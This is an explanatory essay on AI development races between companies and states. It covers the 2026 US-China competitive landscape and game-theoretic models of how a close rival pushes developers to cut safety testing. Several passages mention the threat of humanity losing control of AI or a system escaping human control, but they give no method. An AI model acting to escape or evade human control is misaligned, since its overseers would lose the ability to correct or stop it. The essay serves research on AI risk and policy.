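# AI development races and planning for their worst outcomes

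## What an AI race is and who is taking part

An AI race is a contest among companies or governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, in the belief that the first to succeed will gain far more than the second. The idea took hold in the United States after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of this history and argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race because it served their interests. The main worry is that a developer with a rival close behind may cut corners on safety, spending less time, money or computing power on testing and control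 than it would without competition. Much of the theory of AI races is about when this corner-cutting happens.

People use the word "race" loosely, even in print. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, has no shared definition of racing, and its editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable person.) It therefore helps to define the terms first.

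### Competition, race and arms race

In ordinary competition, rivals want the same customers or prestige, and the runner-up can still do well. A race is a contest in which being first, or ahead, is worth much more than being second. An arms race is a military build-up by rival states, each reacting to the other.

Two firms that sell chatbots are competing rather than racing, however excitedly the press covers their launches. One may have the better model for a few months and win some subscribers, until the other cuts its price, releases an update and wins some of them back. Revenue and market share are the natural measures of success here, as the think tank CEPA notes of the AI industry in general, and a firm with the second-largest share still has a good business.

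Now suppose that the same two firms are each trying to automate AI research. This is a race, because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, makes being first worth much more than being second. If one firm automates its research six months before the other and its systems triple the pace of that research, it will have done eighteen months' worth of work at the old pace by the time its rival does the same. The rival is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability has tripled, and it will keep widening if each generation of systems speeds up the next.

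People disagree about how steep that curve is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. If those bottlenecks slow progress enough, the two firms are back in ordinary competition.

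An AI race may also have no winner. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race between states: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI it has built. Losing control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new, and it would make coming first worthless.

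The third case is two states that buy autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The states are in an arms race if each buys because the other did and both buy more than they otherwise would. Replacing old equipment or supporting a domestic manufacturer doesn't count, even if each state cites the other to justify the spending. An arms race need not be a race in the sense used here, because two navies can match each other ship for ship for decades without any point at which one of them has won.

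*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a race needs a clear finish line. This is why "there is no GDP race". The only finish line the paper identifies in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. That definition would exclude much of the competition between companies. The looser definition is better because it includes this competition, and a firm can feel pressure to cut corners long before world domination is at stake.

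### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory can describe such situations compactly. A player is anyone whose choice affects the others, here a company or a state. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by how much a player likes it, and it need not be money. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, two players, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

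| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players hold back, each gets 3 but could get 4 by racing alone, so this is not an equilibrium. If both race, each gets 2 and would get 0 by holding back alone, so neither has a reason to change. Both racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in this game, although both players would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

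The numbers only rank the outcomes, so an outcome scored 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one scored 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the table to show how they believe people who favour racing see the world. They argue against this view and think the real payoffs are different.

### The field in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest models. China's strength is its number of developers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three US "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. The best known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba.

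How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. These figures run through at least December 2025. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a fair proxy for the national gap, though not the same measure.

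On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model almost twice the size of DeepSeek's largest. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that it ranked third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, and by late November assessments of China's position had become more pessimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and pointed to export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A gap of four to nine months seems a reasonable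 estimate for the year as a whole.

The gap sounds much smaller when estimated in percent. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave around 3 percent. These figures don't form a single series. Bloomberg called 6 percent a record low two months after Stanford's 2.7 percent was reported, so the two almost certainly measured the gap differently.

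Percentages also make the follower's lag look smaller. Epoch's four-month gap between open and closed models came to 8 points on a scale where GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, scored about 152. That is roughly 5 percent, so the same model can be described as 5 percent behind or four months behind. Months are the better unit for a race because what matters is when each competitor reaches a given level.

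All of these figures compare models that the public can use. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and these may matter most for automating research, since a company can use a model on its own code without releasing it. If Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than American companies do, the gap between the two countries' internal models is wider than the gap between their public ones. Outsiders mostly have to guess how wide it is. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and they expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

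Sources disagree about whether all these developers are in the same race. The Austrian institute oiip argued in July 2026 that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes nearly the opposite view, that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies, with China serving as its justification.

The Chinese government's own documents support this second view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. Several Chinese chief executives do say they want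 to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, but a large state programme would need chips and power stations on a scale that is hard to hide, so the absence of any visible effort to gather them is some evidence against one.

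### The dispute over the words "arms race"

Researchers have questioned the language of an AI "race" since at least 2018. That year, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* treated talk of a race and the race itself as separate sources of danger, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" (quoted in Transformer), partly because it could become self-fulfilling. Experts in a Cambridge essay collection gave the same warning in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

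*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) disputes that AI competition is an arms race. It uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. AI spending on that scale could not push growth in total military spending anywhere near Wallace's threshold.

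According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Growth that fast would suggest an arms race if it applied to the whole military budget, which is what Wallace's threshold covers, but $1.8 billion is well under 1 percent of that budget. The figures are also unreliable, since the 2020 estimate is about six times the 2021 request. They stop in 2024 and cover only one of the countries that would have to be involved in an arms race.

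Scharre wrote that most AI investment was private and was not going into weapons, so adding it to the total would weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race. That point has held up better than his figures. According to Caixin Global, the 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, more than a hundred times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI.

His argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, is true, but it is now a weaker reason to reject the term "arms race", because the same premise can also support it. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) started from that premise and concluded that there would be many AI arms races, because the line between civilian and military uses would blur. That line has since blurred. Palantir, which supplies language models to militaries, has won Pentagon contracts worth up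 to $10 billion. In 2026, "arms race" may fit particular purchases, such as autonomous drones, where two states visibly react to each other, but it probably misdescribes the contest among frontier developers.

Scharre thought the competition could do harm, but he preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond. He also advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, because a rival that believes there is one may skimp on testing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree with him about the effect of such talk.

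That shared claim is harder to check than a budget, and the table above shows one reason to be careful with it. With those payoffs, talk changes nothing, because each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Rhetoric can start a race only if a player would hold back when it expected the other to do the same, or if the rhetoric changes the payoffs, for instance by making restraint politically damaging.

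There is decent evidence that it has done so in Washington. Transformer documents many cases of companies invoking China to oppose safety bills and to support military contracts and looser copyright rules. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions in public money to match it; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources, but the episodes are on the record. Some of the people who talk this way also believe it, and the 2018 paper acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy.

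The evidence for Beijing is thin. It consists of remarks like one from a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, who said the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to argue their case. As far as is publicly known, nine years of American talk about a race have not yet led to the Chinese state project it describes.

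## How a close rival can lead a developer to cut safety

Safety work takes time, chips and people that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Its most visible effect is delay. If a company that has finished training a model tests it for two more months instead of releasing it this week, a rival may release first. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) in *AI Safety and Competition*, the early firm benefits because its users' questions and corrections help it improve the model, and because customers who have built their work around one assistant are slow to switch.

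Safety research also has to compete for computing power. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines a lab at full speed that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Those shares are assumptions, but a chip running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time.

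Safety work also takes staff. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes employees at one company who filter papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, build separate models that screen users' requests, attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses, and investigate suspicious accounts. Security slows research too, because letting only a few people reach a model's trained parameters makes them harder for the company's own researchers to use as well as harder to steal.

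A developer without rivals would face all these burdens too, but a close rival adds the risk that a delay loses the whole prize. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI warns that the final stretch of work on AGI could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

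*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report later published in a journal (2016), presents the standard model of this pressure. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome.

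A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so both can be expressed in months of work. Suppose complete safety takes ten months of work and each month skipped adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A capability lead of 0.2 is then a lead of two months.

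Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − D, which is enough to overtake, and expect a payoff of about s − D. The follower stands back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

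The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety level at that limit, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which carries a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing back. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which also yields 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader had chosen 0.5, the follower would have expected 0.25 from standing back and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would have overtaken. A safety level of 0.4 means the leader does four of the ten months of safety work, although it would have done all ten without a rival.

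The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead (D) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

How much safety work the leader can do depends only on the ratio of its lead to enmity, so doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. At enmity 1, the leader can do safety work for exactly as long as its lead, so a two-month lead allows two months of work. Lower enmity allows more, because the follower has less reason to gamble.

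This rule also depends only on the follower's enmity, not the leader's. A leader that would be happy to see its rival succeed still has to cut corners on safety if the rival doesn't feel the same way. This is a problem for any developer that hopes to make a race safer by joining it with good intentions and staying slightly ahead.

Under the rule, if the two teams are exactly level, they take no precautions and disaster is certain, however small their enmity. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's odds. The lead-over-enmity rule is the limiting case without luck. When luck matters a lot, a small cut in safety does little to improve a team's odds, so the teams mostly keep their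 precautions.

Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the Americans and British put speed first. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with certainty, and the example can't separate their effects.

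### Why information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three levels of knowledge: teams that know nobody's capability, including their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the average chance of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more in the race and skipping precautions matters less.

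| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1.5, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, µ = 1.5, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for all the situations it might be in. In most of them it is well ahead or well behind, so a small cut in safety would make disaster more likely without changing who wins. With n teams, the best safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. In the top row this is 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster.

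Once teams learn their own capability, the weak ones know they must take more risk to have a chance of winning. In the top row, a team with capability x now chooses safety x/2. Even the strongest possible team, with capability 1.5, chooses 0.75, the level every team chose when none knew its own capability. All weaker teams choose less, so the winner is almost certain to be less careful than before.

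When everything is public, the danger comes from close races. In the top row, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least 1, which happens in just one race in nine. But public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge, as in the bottom row, where a lead of 0.5 is enough for full precautions and a quarter of races have a lead that large.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this calming effect is usually the stronger one once luck plays a part. In their simulations, public information is the more dangerous kind only when a small lead is very decisive. The threshold is about where a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of victory. When luck matters more than that, teams are better off knowing where their rivals stand.

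The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Accurate information would have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were a close second in space, and they sped up. Both cases involve haste in general rather than skipped precautions, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

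In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could say that total ignorance was close to the truth, since nobody knew which approach to AI would work or how hard it would be. AI companies now know their own resources and can test each other's public models within hours of release, but the models they keep for internal use stay secret. Their situation lies somewhere between private and public information, where the theory's recommendations are least consistent, and the theory doesn't support a general case for secrecy.

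Sharing research is different from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying. He notes that real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and hold some work back, and because foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### The number of competitors

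Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in the top two rows of the table, most of all when teams know nothing. A team in a field of five expects to win only a fifth of the time, so cutting its own precautions adds less to the total risk it faces but raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams. With public information, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and a larger field makes a close second more likely. At µ = 1.5, the average lead shrinks from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five. By this logic, China's dozens of developers add to the danger only if they make it more likely that one of them is close to the front.

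The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking. More teams then make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same general conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and spends less on safety.

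They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect a loss from achieving it. A simple example shows why this can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a disaster costs every firm 100, and that the chance of disaster is 20 percent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −20, which is worse than −12. Dziuda explains in an interview with her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win.

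Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if fewer firms than the critical number are competing, because the firms spend enough of the extra money on safety, but they make it more dangerous in a more crowded field. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only two or three firms were racing.

Gan models a similar effect. In his model, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs devote 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance, and four devote 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. He took the 75 percent from a published scenario and tuned the model to reproduce it, so the figures are not forecasts. The model's main result is that both figures rise with the number of labs. This happens because each lab counts only the harm to itself from the danger it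 creates, and that share of the harm shrinks as the number of labs grows.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors can be the worst number and that adding more makes each of them less reckless. He later co-wrote the 2026 paper with the opposite result, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. In the 2025 model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The incentive to be reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. With more players, taking a small extra risk is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe is nearly as bad as before.

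This result depends heavily on the single threshold. In the model, all players end up with the same restrictions, so if one player's technology is safe at that level, so is everyone else's, and a tenth player adds no danger. Real AI systems can fail separately, so ten of them give ten chances of failure. Polborn also finds that the most reckless player alone determines how much restraint is possible, so a newcomer who is more reckless than the rest can still make things worse. More competitors near the front probably raise the overall risk, but his model casts doubt on whether a merger from three firms to two would reduce it much, since two are enough for a dangerous race.

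### Assumptions that change the result

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers choose again with every AI system, and their leaders may become much more careful if they believe the next one could be catastrophic. In that case, the model would be too pessimistic. In models where rivals respond to each other over time, they can even show restraint without an agreement. But repeated choices can also reduce safety if each team cuts its precautions a little whenever the other does, which is how Armstrong and colleagues imagine real teams reaching the equilibrium.

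In a two-round model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to release their AI now or test it for another period, and a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. Early release is more likely when being first wins more of the market. It is also more likely when the two technologies are similar, since a firm gains most by going first when both products turn out to be safe and would otherwise split the market. But if private testing is unreliable, similarity also gives a firm a reason to wait, because it can learn from what happens when its rival releases first. Sometimes both firms wait longer than would be best for them jointly. This incentive to wait can offset the pressure to release early when the risk is an ordinary product failure, but not when it is a disaster that nobody can undo by withdrawing the product, such as losing control of a system.

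Contrary to another assumption, some safety work clearly doesn't slow development. Making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Better safety methods also lower the danger at any given pace, but developers may use part of that gain to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Safety research is still well worth having in his model, but the labs' faster pace cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

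The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Suppose instead that the follower fears it less, and rates disaster at 0.25 rather than 0. In the worked example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader then has to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.3 to stay in front, even though it fears disaster as much as before. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent. The follower's attitude limits how safe the leader can be, much as the most reckless player's does in Polborn's model. A follower that believes the risk is exaggerated would have a similar effect, and AI developers disagree widely about the risk.

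The payoffs also cover only those in the race. Gan leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes, and the firms in Choi and colleagues' model pay for only part of the harm they cause. Even a level of safety that was ideal for every developer could be too low for everyone else.

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losing team also runs dangerous tests, each team's own care protects it less, because the other team can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that teams then take fewer precautions. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities and have enmity 1, safety falls by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, unless the teams already had enough reason for caution to choose maximum safety.

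### Whether safety helps a firm compete

All these models treat safety as a handicap in the race, but one objection is that customers want safe products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses will pay for, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Some evidence supports this. Salesforce's head of technology partnerships said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. By late 2025 Anthropic was earning slightly more than OpenAI from selling developers access to its models, despite being the smaller company.

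The objection is stronger than it may seem, because a minimum level of safety that constrains only the follower can make the leader safer too. Suppose, in the worked example, that customers abandon any product with safety below 0.3, so that a team gains nothing by going lower. The leader was already above that level, at 0.4, but the follower can no longer threaten to cut its safety to 0.2. With a lead of 0.2 over a rival that won't go below 0.3, the leader can raise its own safety to 0.5 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 percent.

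It still leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster, because customers reward only safety that they can see and that benefits them. A bank can check whether a chatbot leaks its data, but it can't easily check whether the same developer's next system might escape human control. An escape would hurt the bank's competitors just as much, so customers have little reason to pay extra to reduce that risk.

Drug makers compete fiercely to be first, yet they rarely cut safety to get there. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to the regulators who must approve each drug, the large damages that companies pay when a drug does harm, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. AI developers face little regulation or liability of this kind, and their customers find safety hard to judge.

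The case of Anthropic is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Kahn writes that its model won business customers largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding, and that its rivals' models were considerably cheaper. Two months later, Amodei said in an interview that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Both of his statements can be true, since only some safety work helps to win customers.

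Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 also supports this point. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close and rather critical reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow the growth of AI capabilities only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. Outside evaluation may reassure customers, but the company would lose its place in the race if it slowed down alone.

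## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game rivals are in

Anthropic says it will slow down only if the whole industry does. If every rival did slow down, the company might then do best by speeding up again. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and someone would have to enforce an agreement to slow down. Or the company might prefer to stay slow, which would make the situation a stag hunt, and it would only need to know that the others had slowed too. In a third game, chicken, each side tries to make the other give way.

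All three games have two players, who each race or hold back. They differ only in how the players rank the four outcomes.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
| **Stag hunt** | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| **Chicken** | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race |

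Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up racing. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis (1978) applies to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so he leaves his post only if he expects someone else to. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits.

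Chicken also has two equilibria, but in each of them one side races and the other gives way, and both sides would rather be the one that races. A side that is sure its rival will race does best to hold back, so each wants to convince the other that it will race, for instance by making a commitment it can't undo or by seeming irrational.

A description of an AI risk is rarely enough to tell which game the rivals are in. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks with six standard games, and each risk fitted three of them on average. The instructions were deliberately inclusive, but that doesn't fully explain the overlap. The paper's example of a prisoner's dilemma is two states developing autonomous weapons, but they would be in a stag hunt if each preferred a working ban to having the weapons alone.

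### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Suppose a player gets 10 for winning alone, 6 for joint restraint, 5 for a shared race and 1 for losing, while a disaster gives each player −20. Joint restraint is safe, but if either side races, there is some chance of disaster. The calculations below take averages of these payoffs, so the size of the differences between them matters as well as their order.

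If the chance of disaster is 10 percent:

- racing alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7;
- both racing is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5;
- holding back alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.

Racing alone is worth more than the 6 from joint restraint, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of the −20 outcome rises to 20 percent, racing alone is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is less than joint restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

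| | 10% risk | 20% risk | 10% with one racer, 40% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Hold back alone | −1.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

The switch comes when racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint. If p is the chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. That equals 6, the value of joint restraint, when p is 4/30, or about 13 percent.

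The value of losing doesn't appear in that sum. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point against people who think fear of a rival's victory rules out an agreement. But once the players are in a stag hunt, that fear does affect how much they must trust each other. If the other side holds back with probability x, then at 20 percent risk, holding back is worth 6x − 3.2(1 − x) and racing is worth 4x, so a player should hold back if x is at least 62 percent. If losing were worth −10 instead of 1, with nothing else changed, x would have to be at least 86 percent.

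The last column of the table assumes that two racers push each other into taking bigger risks. If both race, each can then expect a payoff of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5. That is worse than holding back while the other races, so the game is chicken. A player should race only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other will hold back.

Some beliefs remove the dilemma altogether. If one racer created a 20 percent risk and two created a 40 percent risk, each side would do best to hold back whatever the other did. Someone might instead value a shared race at 7 and put the risk at 2 percent. Both racing would then be worth 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × (−20) = 6.46, which is more than joint restraint. People who think that advanced AI will be safe and that everyone will share the benefits see the race roughly this way, and they have no reason to want a treaty.

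Under the blog post's general formula, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k). Here, a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, both compared with nobody building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The threshold is 10 percent if k is 9 and 1 percent if k is 99. Hunter Ash, whose argument the post quotes, had written that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%", but the formula gives a threshold that high only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

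According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. A 10 percent risk would make the race a stag hunt if k is at least 9, but k is 6.5 in the worked example, so 10 percent is not quite enough there. Estimates like theirs are close to the threshold, so small differences in how people value the outcomes can change which game they are in. Leaders may also have a personal reason to want superintelligence soon, since, as one commenter on the post noted, it might save them from dying of old age.

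### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". They try to show that racing is a mistake given two assumptions that they attribute to people who favour it.

The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. That objection weakens the case for racing as much as it weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument. An objection more damaging to their argument is that an advantage can be worth racing for without being decisive. It might bring wealth and influence, for example, without giving a rival any reason to go to war.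 Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals could keep up if progress were gradual, but a state might still want to be a few years ahead.

They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival unaware of superintelligence isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it. But a government may start early because it expects its rival to take superintelligence seriously later, and its own project may convince the rival to do so.

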